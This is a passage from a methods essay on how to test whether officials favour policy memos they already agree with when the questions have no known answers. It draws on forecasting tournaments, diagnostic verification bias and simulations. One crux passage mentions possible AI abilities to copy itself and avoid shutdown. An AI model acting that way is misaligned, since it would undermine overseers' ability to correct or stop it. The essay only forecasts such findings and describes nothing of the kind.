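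These accuracy rates are invented, and nobody knows the real rates for questions about the distant future. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes extending track-record methods to long horizons as an open problem.

A strategic question never gets an answer, and people may treat evidence differently when they know they won't learn the truth. In *Motivated Beliefs and Anticipation of Uncertainty Resolution*, Drobner (2020) had 200 students take an IQ-related quiz and estimate their rank in a group of four. Half then read that they would learn their true rank at the end, and the other half read that they wouldn't. Everyone received a clue about their rank and estimated it again.

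Students who expected never to find out followed Bayes' rule much more closely when revising their beliefs after good news than after bad news. For each extra place the rule required them to move, they moved 0.67 of a place after good news and 0.08 after bad news. Among students who expected to find out, the figures were 0.53 and 0.65, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Batmanov and Grigoryeva (2023), in *Motivated Beliefs & Anticipation of Uncertainty Resolution*, reproduced these results from the original data, but several estimates lost statistical significance when they excluded students who had made basic errors in updating. The contrast between the two groups is also uncertain. The gap between good and bad news was 0.70 larger among students who expected no answer, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.39, so it is just under two standard errors from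 zero.

The students were also judging their own ability, which most people would like to be high. An official who has defended a policy may similarly want to be right about it, but an official with no stake in it may not.

Even a short wait may bring the bias back. In Cordes, Friedrichsen and Schudy's *Motivated Beliefs Under Delayed Uncertainty Resolution* (2025), participants knew they would learn their rank four weeks later, and they gave bad news less weight than good news. If raters behave similarly, a test that reveals the answers straight after the last memo will understate their bias. Researchers could check this by telling half the raters that they will see the answers immediately after the last memo and the rest that they will see them a month later.

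It is harder to compensate for not seeing the results of the policy that wasn't chosen. Morris, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute about its next tournaments, suggests asking how likely an outcome is if society follows a particular policy. Researchers can check such forecasts only for the policy society follows. If a country slows AI development and has no disaster, they can't test forecasts of what would have happened without the slowdown.

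### Vague wording and high stakes

A resolution rule stops raters from changing the question after they see the evidence. Without one, an official who reads strong evidence that licensing AI developers would fail can decide that "slowing AI" really meant limiting computer chips.

Similarly, students in Drobner's study who expected no answer rated the quiz about one point more important for study and work, on a seven-point scale, after good news than after bad. Students who expected an answer showed no significant difference. People may therefore protect a belief by changing what the evidence means to them, and a vague question makes this easier.

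Vagueness can also make fair raters look biased. An official who wants licences may reject a memo that argues for slowing AI because the memo proposes a ban. A researcher who assumed the official would agree with the memo would misread the rejection. The direction in the table is therefore only probable.

The effect of high stakes is harder to predict. People may think more carefully when a mistake would have serious consequences, but paying raters for accuracy has had mixed results. Drobner cites a 2018 experiment in which people's preference for good news weakened when they felt under immediate threat, but a danger that may arrive in 20 years probably doesn't feel immediate.

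A question that matters enormously to a country may matter very little to the rater personally. If 50 officials mark a memo, one official's mark hardly affects the country's policy, but that official could still lose some friends at work by supporting an unpopular conclusion.

### Values and commitment

The bill question asks only what will happen. The AI question also asks what a country should risk, and for whose benefit.

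Stanovich and Toplak (2023), in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, distinguish testable beliefs from distal beliefs, which neither observation nor experts can directly verify. "Health care is the second-largest item in the US federal budget" is testable, whereas "Americans spend too much on health care" is distal. They argue that myside bias, or favouring one's own side, mainly affects distal beliefs. The belief bias in the syllogism experiments concerns testable ones, and education reduces it more easily than myside bias. A test of testable questions would therefore miss the beliefs that people defend most strongly.

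Myside bias differs from agreement bias because most studies of it don't check people's preference for their own side against a track record. Stanovich and Toplak acknowledge that it's often hard to show that the preference is irrational.

Some disagreement over strategic advice may be about values rather than facts. An official who marks down a memo for putting economic growth above safety hasn't misjudged any evidence, so no known answer could show that the official was wrong. Researchers should therefore ask separately what slowing AI would do and whether the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks. A track record can reveal errors only in answers to the first question.

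Commitment to a view tends to make this bias worse. Stanovich and Toplak describe research in which people nearly always thought they could argue well for their strongest convictions, but couldn't. Committed officials may also know more, which would justify giving more weight to whether advice agrees with their views. But specialists in DellaVigna and Vivalt's data were no more accurate than other academics, so commitment and expertise don't guarantee greater accuracy. A researcher can include some of this commitment in the test by recruiting officials who publicly defended a policy before its results came out.

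### Why passing the test doesn't certify a rater

A ministry could use a single test to choose which officials review memos on any subject only if those who showed no bias on one subject were also unbiased on the others.

Toplak and Stanovich (2003), in *Associations between myside bias on an informal reasoning task and amount of post-secondary education*, asked 112 students for arguments for and against their own position on three issues. Students who strongly favoured their own side on one issue didn't necessarily do so on the others. Stanovich and Toplak reviewed this and later research and concluded that myside bias depends more on the belief than on the person. Some beliefs reliably produce more of it than others, and a person's bias on one subject is a poor predictor of their bias on another.

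General tests of good thinking don't solve the problem. Questionnaires about open-mindedness predict how well people avoid many other biases, but Stanovich and Toplak found that these questionnaires don't predict who avoids myside bias. According to *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence*, intelligence is also only very weakly related to it.

Other studies have found somewhat more consistency. Stolp and colleagues found moderate correlations between people's bias about climate and their bias about migration. But both subjects divide left from right, so strong partisans could be biased about both without being biased about, say, hospital management. In *A common factor underlying individual differences in confirmation bias* (2024), Berthet, Teovanović and de Gardelle gave 200 people nine tasks and found that a common factor explained some of the variation. But those tasks involved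 testing hypotheses few people care about, such as a rule about numbers. In *On a generality of confirmation bias* (2024), however, Teovanović and Berthet found that biases in searching for evidence, weighing it and remembering it were too weakly related to support a single general factor.

If bias on one subject is only weakly correlated with bias on another, an official's unbiased result on the first should do little to reassure a ministry about the second. Suppose, for illustration, that bias averages 15 points on both trade and AI, with a standard deviation of 15 points between officials, and that the correlation between the two subjects is 0.3. An official who shows no bias on trade is one standard deviation below the average. The best estimate of that official's bias on AI is 15 − 0.3 × 15, or 10.5 points. If bias follows a bell curve, there is still a 77% chance that the official favours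 their own side on AI, compared with 84% for an untested official.

This calculation assumes the researcher measured the official's bias on trade perfectly. Measurement error would make the certificate even less informative. The ministry would learn more by testing many officials on resolved questions about AI policy, because the bias seems to depend on the subject.

### What the existential risk tournament found

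If people who forecast well over three years also judged distant risks better, forecasters' records on resolved questions would at least show whose beliefs about AI deserve more weight. The Forecasting Research Institute looked for this link in its 2022 tournament on threats to humanity. Its follow-up report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

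The correlations between participants' accuracy on those questions and their estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The better forecasters were not consistently more or less worried about the future.

This doesn't show that short-run skill is useless for judging distant risks. Nobody knows yet who is right about the year 2100, so the institute could only compare people's short-run accuracy with their opinions about it. And 38 questions give a noisy measure of each person's skill, which pushes any measured correlation towards zero.

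The finding also concerns forecasting accuracy, so it bears on raters' bias only indirectly. Someone can forecast well and still mark down every memo they disagree with. But the finding does mean the ministry can't yet use short-run scores to decide which side's prior beliefs about AI risk are more reliable.

The resolved questions also weren't typical of strategic ones. Many were about rare events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The Forecasting Research Institute found that individual forecasters did no better than two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Such questions favour raters who expect no change, but people who argue about slowing AI often disagree about whether something unprecedented will happen.

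Where things did change quickly, the participants underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7% chance to the results that AI systems achieved on four benchmarks, and experts had given 24.6%. Superforecasters' median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes, and experts' was 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. A correction based on the climate questions would have made the AI forecasts worse.

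The tournament revealed another difficulty with using near-term questions as substitutes. Morris reports that experts and superforecasters often agreed about the short run but disagreed strongly about the existential risks that the short-run questions were supposed to predict. If both sides expect the same events by 2030, those events can't show which side is right about 2100.

Months of discussion hardly reduced the disagreement about human extinction from AI. The question has no known answer, so nobody can tell whether the disagreement persisted because of agreement bias.

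### How the choice of questions can exaggerate bias

Psychologists have argued at length about whether their choice of questions created a bias. In a typical study of overconfidence, people say which of two countries has the larger population and how sure they are, from 50% to 100%. For years, such studies found that people's confidence exceeded their accuracy.

In 1991, Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting proposed that people had seemed overconfident in earlier studies because researchers had picked too many trick questions. Someone who assumes that the more famous of two cities is larger will usually be right, but quiz writers favour the exceptions. When Gigerenzer and his colleagues drew cities at random, overconfidence nearly disappeared, and Juslin obtained a similar result in 1994. Griffin and Tversky objected in 1992 that the random questions were easier, since people got 72% of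 the city questions right and only 53% of the general-knowledge ones. They also found overconfidence on harder questions about US states.

Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, tested this objection by combining 130 sets of results.

| | Questions picked by researchers (95 sets) | Questions drawn at random (35 sets) |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 73% | 73% |
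| Right answers | 64% | 72% |
| Overconfidence | 9 points | 1 point |
| Overconfidence when both kinds were equally hard | 10 points | 5 points |

The last row compares only harder sets, on which people got about 65% of answers right. Difficulty explains part of the original difference, but picked questions still produced twice as much overconfidence.

Juslin and colleagues argue that much of the link between difficulty and overconfidence comes from the method of measurement. For example, the confidence scale starts at 50%, so someone who is guessing can overstate their confidence but can't understate it. But their data cover only two-choice general-knowledge questions. The textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* describes experiments in which people were 10 to 15% overconfident when predicting their own and other people's everyday behaviour.

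Tests of agreement bias face the same problem, because researchers look for questions that split raters evenly. Suppose an official is normally right 70% of the time, and so gives memos they agree with a 70% chance of being right and memos they disagree with a 30% chance. If the memos are chosen at random, the official's usual record justifies exactly that 40-point gap. But if the official is right only half the time on the test, the justified gap is zero, and a well-calibrated official seems to have a 40-point bias.

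This may partly explain why the judges in Carro and colleagues' study looked biased, since only 48.5% of the judges' first answers were right. Telling raters about the even split in advance should help, but it may not fully break a habit that is useful elsewhere.

Drawing questions at random would avoid the problem, provided the researcher knows what to draw them from. Hoffrage and Hertwig describe how Egon Brunswik studied people's perception of size outside the laboratory. He repeatedly interrupted a participant and asked what was most conspicuous to her at that moment, so that the test would include the kinds of things she normally saw. The ministry could similarly sample at random from the memos it received over the past five years. But only memos with checkable conclusions could go into the test, and officials may be better at judging those memos than the others.

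Ready-made sets of forecasting questions are even less representative of the ministry's work. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) points out that one widely used set includes questions about chess players' ratings and another includes questions about podcast rankings.

The size of this error on strategic questions is unknown. A test on evenly split questions will overstate officials' bias if they are right about AI policy 70% of the time, but it may have the correct benchmark if they are right only half the time.

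### Why resolved questions are still useful

Raters who expect someone to check their answers have a reason to be careful. If they still give advice they agree with 12 points more credit than it deserves, and the questions aren't unusually tricky, they are unlikely to be fairer on strategic questions, where nobody can check. Drobner's students seemed more even-handed when they expected to learn the truth, and Rathje and colleagues' participants accepted more true headlines that went against their views when they expected a score and had read a message about reputation.

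Finding no bias is much less informative. The same officials might judge memos about past trade bills fairly because they don't care about those bills, or because they know the answers will be revealed. The ministry would be wrong to conclude that they would be as fair about slowing AI.

Resolved questions can also show whether a remedy does more harm than good. Suppose the ministry starts giving officials a memo from each side, and the officials begin to accept more advice they disagree with. They may have become fairer or just easier to persuade. Nobody could tell which from strategic questions, but on resolved questions the ministry can check how much of the extra advice was correct.

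## Estimating how far a result carries over

The ministry can directly measure how much officials favour memos they agree with on strategic questions, such as whether to slow AI development. It can ask officials what they believe, give them memos for or against at random, and compare their ratings. But it can calculate the track-record benchmark only on resolved questions, so it has to estimate the *excess gap* (officials' preference for congenial memos minus that benchmark) on strategic ones.

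### Reweighting by type of question

Suppose the excess gap depends mainly on how contentious and how ambiguous a question is. People who aren't taking the test can sort the resolved and the strategic questions into types by the same criteria. They could judge contention from a survey of how strongly each side holds its view. To judge ambiguity, two of them could independently write a resolution rule for each question and check whether the rules match. The researcher then measures the excess gap for each type of resolved question and averages the gaps, weighting each type by its share of the strategic questions.

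In this invented example, the questions differ only in contention.

| | Excess gap | Share of resolved questions | Share of strategic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low contention | 5 points | 80% | 20% |
| High contention | 25 points | 20% | 80% |
| **Average excess gap** | | **9 points** | **21 points** |

The officials behave the same way in both columns. The average rises from 9 to 21 points only because strategic questions are more often contentious.

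Reweighting makes the estimate less precise because most of the weight falls on the type with fewer questions. If the test has 200 questions, the 40 contentious ones carry 80% of the weight. Assuming that results vary equally from question to question in both types, the standard error is 80% larger than for the simple average, so the 200 questions give about the same precision as a simple average of 62. A researcher who knows the strategic mix in advance should therefore look for a larger number of contentious questions at the start.

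The method assumes that questions of the same type produce the same excess gap whether or not they resolve. That may be wrong, since people seem to be less even-handed when they expect never to learn the answer. If the excess gap on contentious strategic questions were actually 35 points, the average would be 29, and the error couldn't be detected from the resolved data.

Ambiguity is harder to deal with than contention. In a class published by Edge (2015), the psychologist Philip Tetlock said that questions in forecasting tournaments have to be "micro" because they must be rigorously resolvable. A set of resolved questions will therefore contain hardly any vague ones, so a researcher can't correct for the shortage by giving them more weight.

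### Bounds for questions that never resolve

When a type has no resolved questions, the researcher can assume a range for its excess gap and calculate how much the average varies across that range. Suppose 10% of the strategic questions have low contention, 60% have high contention and 30% are of a type that never resolves. The first two types, with excess gaps of 5 and 25 points, contribute 0.1 × 5 + 0.6 × 25 = 15.5 points to the average. If the excess gap on the remaining 30% is between 0 and 60 points, they add between 0 and 18 points, so the average lies between 15.5 and 33.5 points.

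The ministry can get the 0 and the 60 from its own officials' ratings. Suppose they rate congenial memos 60 points higher than uncongenial ones on the questions that never resolve. If their beliefs are accurate enough to justify the whole difference, the excess gap is 0. If their beliefs are no better than guesses, a memo's agreement with them deserves no weight, and the excess gap is 60. If the difference in ratings were only 30 points, the upper limit would fall to 24.5.

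Even this range leaves out some possibilities. Officials who are wrong more often than right would have an excess gap above 60. Officials who trust uncongenial advice too much, as Rahman and colleagues' judges may have done, would have a negative gap. If the researcher allows for a gap as low as −20 points, the lower limit drops from 15.5 to 9.5. The limits also leave out sampling error in the 5 and the 25, so the researcher should widen the range at both ends.

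### The same problem in medicine

Doctors face a similar problem when they evaluate a test for a disease but can confirm the diagnosis in only some patients. De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011), in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, call this partial verification. For example, surgeons can biopsy a spot that a scan flags as possible cancer, but if the scan shows nothing, they don't know where to cut. A study that counts only the patients who had biopsies will misjudge the scan's accuracy.

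Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example with 500 patients.

| Scan result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Biopsy found disease | Estimated total with disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of the 55 with the disease, or 91%. But only a tenth of the patients with normal scans had a biopsy, so the study didn't find most of the cases the scan missed. Begg and Greenes proposed a correction in 1983. If 5 of the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans had the disease, then about 50 of all 400 patients with normal scans probably had it. By the same reasoning, about 67 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans probably had it too. The scan therefore detected about 67 of 117 cases, or 57%.

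This uses the same arithmetic as reweighting, with patients in place of questions and a biopsy in place of a resolution. The correction has been used for decades, so its failures are well known, and they also apply to the ministry.

The correction fails if nobody in a group has a biopsy, and it is unreliable if very few do. Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, used it in a study that gave 403 men three screening tests for prostate cancer. Of the 221 men who tested negative on all three, only one had a biopsy, and he had it because software had flagged something on his scan. The correction has to treat him as typical of the other 220.

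A few cases can also change a corrected figure a lot. If biopsies in Cronin and Vickers' example had found disease in two patients with normal scans instead of five, the corrected figure would be 77% instead of 57%. It would be 87% with one patient and 100% with none. A ministry with only three or four resolved questions of the most contentious type would have the same problem.

The correction also assumes that only the scan result determines who has a biopsy. If doctors also chose patients who looked ill, the biopsied patients with normal scans would be sicker than those with normal scans who had no biopsy. Researchers can adjust for any reason they have recorded, but de Groot and colleagues point out that the data can't show whether unrecorded reasons matter. Newer methods, such as those in Arifin and Yusof's *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*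 (2025), still depend on this assumption.

Policy questions with known answers may well differ from those without. A government might pay for a rigorous evaluation only when it is willing to see the policy fail, and then the questions with known answers would be the ones officials care least about. Ratings of how contentious each question is would capture some of this difference, but probably not all of it.

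Day and colleagues recommend giving biopsies to a random share of patients whose tests were negative. The ministry can sometimes do the equivalent by commissioning evaluations for a random share of open questions about past policies, since many remain open only because nobody has paid to answer them. This won't work for one-off decisions such as slowing AI development.

If a panel of experts supplies the missing answers, the researcher should report results based on its verdicts separately from results based on events. De Groot and colleagues warn against treating a second-best check as equal to the best one. They describe a study of a quick test for elbow fractures in which most patients who passed got a follow-up phone call instead of an X-ray. Using the X-rays alone, they estimated that the test was less reliable at ruling out fractures than the study had reported and fell short of its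 97% target. An expert panel could mislead the ministry more seriously. If the panel shares the officials' views on AI, officials who favour their own side will appear to be right.

### Questions that resolve late

Some questions seem unanswerable when people rate advice about them but turn out to have answers later. An archive might open after 30 years and reveal what another government intended, or a neighbouring country might adopt the rejected policy and provide a comparison. If the ministry has kept its officials' beliefs and ratings, it can then score them against the answers. Such ratings are valuable because the officials gave them without expecting anyone to check.

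In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues did this with forecasts. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked experts how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 experts also forecast changes to national borders. The last of these questions could not be scored until 2022.

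Specialists in nuclear proliferation forecast it better than people from other fields, but specialists in border disputes had no such advantage on borders in the short run. Accuracy also fell faster on borders as forecasts extended further into the future. If experience doesn't make officials more accurate about next year, it would be unwise to set a benchmark for 25-year questions on the assumption that their beliefs justify much preference for memos they agree with.

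The evidence is limited, though. Tetlock and colleagues describe small samples, crude measures of expertise and forecasters who had little time to think. They also chose slow-changing subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance.

The answers were still open to some dispute, even with a clear rule about what counted as a nuclear power. The specialists' advantage grew when the researchers rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired a bomb before 2022, and disappeared when they assumed that a nuclear war had occurred. A single event that nearly happened can therefore change which group looks well informed, so a researcher with only a few late answers should rescore them under similar assumptions.

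Even when a question is eventually answered, the answer doesn't show what would have happened under the alternative policy. By 2022 people could see which countries had nuclear weapons, but not which would have had them under a different treaty. The questions that eventually resolve may also be unusual, so the researcher should check whether they are as contentious and ambiguous as the questions that are still open.

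### Near-term questions that would change minds

A researcher who can't wait 25 years can look for cruxes, near-term questions whose answers would change people's views on the strategic question. The Forecasting Research Institute searched for them in an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. In April and May 2023, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, debated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100. Over eight weeks, the median estimate fell from 25% to 20% in the worried group and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics.

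The institute gives an example of how a crux might work. Someone puts the risk at 25% and thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, they will lower their estimate to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, they will raise it to 29.7%. The average of these two figures, weighted by their probabilities, is 25%, as it should be, but the person's view will change either way.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that the answer could be expected to narrow the disagreement between a typical pair of participants by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

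The ministry could write memos for both answers to such a question, collect officials' ratings now and score the ratings in 2030. Officials who have taken a side on AI would have more reason to resist an unwelcome memo about dangerous abilities than one about an old trade bill. The test would therefore include some of the commitment to a side that is missing from tests using ordinary resolved questions.

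However, the two groups' best cruxes were mostly different. The worried group's cruxes tended to be about research on making AI safe, while the sceptics' tended to be about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power. A question that one official cares a lot about may hardly interest a colleague on the other side, so the ministry should include cruxes from each side and compare how both groups respond to them. As with other test questions, it should choose ones on which officials are split.

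Even after one of the best cruxes resolved, about 95% of the disagreement would remain. An official could judge every memo about the crux fairly and still be biased about what the answer means. For example, a sceptic might accept strong evidence that AI systems can copy themselves and then decide that this was never important. The institute leaves open how much the results in 2030 should change anyone's view of 2100.

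### Simulated worlds

In a computer simulation, researchers can go back and try the other policy. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, used this idea in its FOCUS programme, which studied how well people judge what would have happened if something had been different. IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* explains that little research had examined whether such judgements were accurate, although organisations rely on them whenever they draw lessons from a failure.

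Tetlock, who worked on FOCUS, said in 80,000 Hours' *Prof Tetlock on why accurate forecasting matters for everything* that people tend to imagine alternative histories that suit their politics. American conservatives were sure that the Cold War would have continued without President Reagan, and liberals were sure that it would have ended anyway. He compared this to running a medical trial and making up the control group's results.

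Quartz's *How individuals and companies can get better at making decisions* describes the first round of FOCUS, in which 30 superforecasters answered 100 questions about four simulations. One was the strategy game Civilization V, with the computer controlling every civilisation. Forecasters read a 57-page account of a game that the Incas had come to dominate, then estimated how the Incas would have done if the river around their capital had dried up at the start. The researchers had rerun the game many times with and without the river, so they knew the river's average effect.

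The superforecasters' team came first, scoring 0.6 standard deviations above a control group of students training to be intelligence analysts. Epidemiologists did badly on a simulated pandemic even though it was based on the kinds of models they knew.

To test agreement bias, a researcher could replace the forecasting task with memos that argue for different answers. Running the simulation 1,000 times would nearly eliminate luck from the gold labels, because the researcher could check a memo's stated probability against how often the event happened.

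Newer tools make this easier. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) used Freeciv, a free Civilization-like game. Their software copies a saved game, makes one change, such as giving a civilisation 500 gold, and plays on, so it can score forecasts for the game both with and without the change. They tested 30 AI models on ordinary forecasts in the game, without any such change. The models' ranking had a correlation of 0.43 with their ranking on real forecasting questions and 0.48 with an index of general ability, so the models that did well on both sets of forecasts may simply have been more capable. The study did not test whether bias carries over, and Lee, Merrill and Karger caution that skill against the game's rule-following opponents may not transfer to a world with opponents who adapt.

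The main thing missing from a game is the commitment that seems to make people biased about strategic questions, since nobody has built a career on views about how the game turns out. Raters would be more committed if the simulation were of a real controversy. FOCUS asked how far closing schools early would have slowed the pandemic on a fictional island, and many people have had firm opinions about school closures since 2020. But the answer in a simulation like this depends on what its designers assumed about how children spread disease, so a rater who rejects the correct memo may be biased or may have good reason to think that real schools work differently. The researcher can reduce this problem by telling raters the main assumptions and asking only about the simulated island.

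### Measures that need no answer

A measure that doesn't depend on knowing the right answer can be taken on resolved and strategic questions alike. He and colleagues' Martingale Score, introduced earlier as a check on AI judges, is one example. It comes from a regression across many questions:

change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × starting belief + error

The score is β₁. If it is 0.1, a belief that starts at 80% will on average move 5 percentage points further upwards than one that starts at 30%, since 0.1 × (80 − 30) = 5. The score should be zero for someone who follows Bayes' rule.

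He and colleagues calculated the score for six AI models reasoning step by step. It averaged 0.037 per step on forecasting questions and 0.103 on opinions from a web forum where people invite others to change their minds. If the score tracks agreement bias, these averages suggest the bias is larger on questions without answers, as the ministry fears.

Resolved questions showed that the Martingale Score is useful for AI models, because it was linked to their forecasting accuracy. The ministry could run a similar check by calculating each official's Martingale Score and excess gap on the same resolved questions. If officials with high scores also have large excess gaps, the ministry could use their scores on strategic questions to predict their excess gaps there.

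Yet the relationship may not hold on other kinds of questions. He and colleagues also tested models on predicting which papers a conference would accept, but did not show that higher scores went with lower accuracy there. They suggest that acceptance decisions are too noisy to serve as correct answers. They may be right, but the result would be the same if the measure worked on forecasting and failed elsewhere. Strategic questions have no known answers, so such a failure would go unnoticed there.

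Even a large difference in scores can have a harmless cause. People who think longer about whether a policy is fair may become surer because they understand their own values better, but the score counts this as entrenchment. Like other tests that don't require a known answer, it also does not detect overconfidence in the starting belief.

The way the ministry assigns memos also matters. He et al. measured how beliefs changed as models reasoned by themselves, whereas the ministry would show officials memos for a randomly chosen side. In the earlier example, a fair rater who is 70% sure of an answer should rise to 82% after a memo supporting it and fall to 54% after an equally strong memo against it. If both memos are equally likely, the rater's belief falls by 2 points on average, while that of a rater who starts at 30% rises by 2 points. These fair raters would therefore have a Martingale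 Score of about −0.1, and a biased rater could score zero and look fair.

Random error in the recorded starting beliefs also lowers the score. If it accounts for 10% of the variation in those beliefs, it will lower a fair rater's score by another 0.1. The ministry should therefore compare scores between resolved and strategic questions only if the memos for both are similarly persuasive and it records starting beliefs the same way.

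### What to report

Alongside the overall average, researchers should report the excess gap for each type of question, its standard error, and the number of questions and raters used to estimate it. Readers who disagree about the mix of strategic questions can then reweight the results. Researchers should also report who sorted the questions into types, how often the sorters agreed, and whether they had seen the results.

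De Groot and colleagues ask medical researchers to state how many patients went unverified and how they differed from the rest. The equivalent here is to report the share of strategic questions that resemble no resolved question, and to compare the two sets on contention, ambiguity, time horizon and the raters' personal commitment. Results from expert panels, cruxes and simulations should each have their own line, because averaging them with results from real events would hide how much each one leaves out.

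The assumptions about unresolved questions belong next to the estimate, stated precisely enough for readers to dispute them. "Between 15.5 and 33.5 points, if the excess gap on questions that never resolve is between 0 and 60" is more useful than "about 25 points", the approximate midpoint of that range.

The report should also say how large the excess gap on the questions that never resolve would have to be to change a decision. Suppose the ministry will pay for a second reader on every strategic memo if the average excess gap is above 10 points. The types with data contribute 15.5 points to that average, so the ministry should hire the readers unless the excess gap on the questions that never resolve is below about −18 points, meaning that officials give agreement too little weight. If the threshold is 25 points, the decision depends on whether that gap is above about 32 points, which the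 test can't measure.
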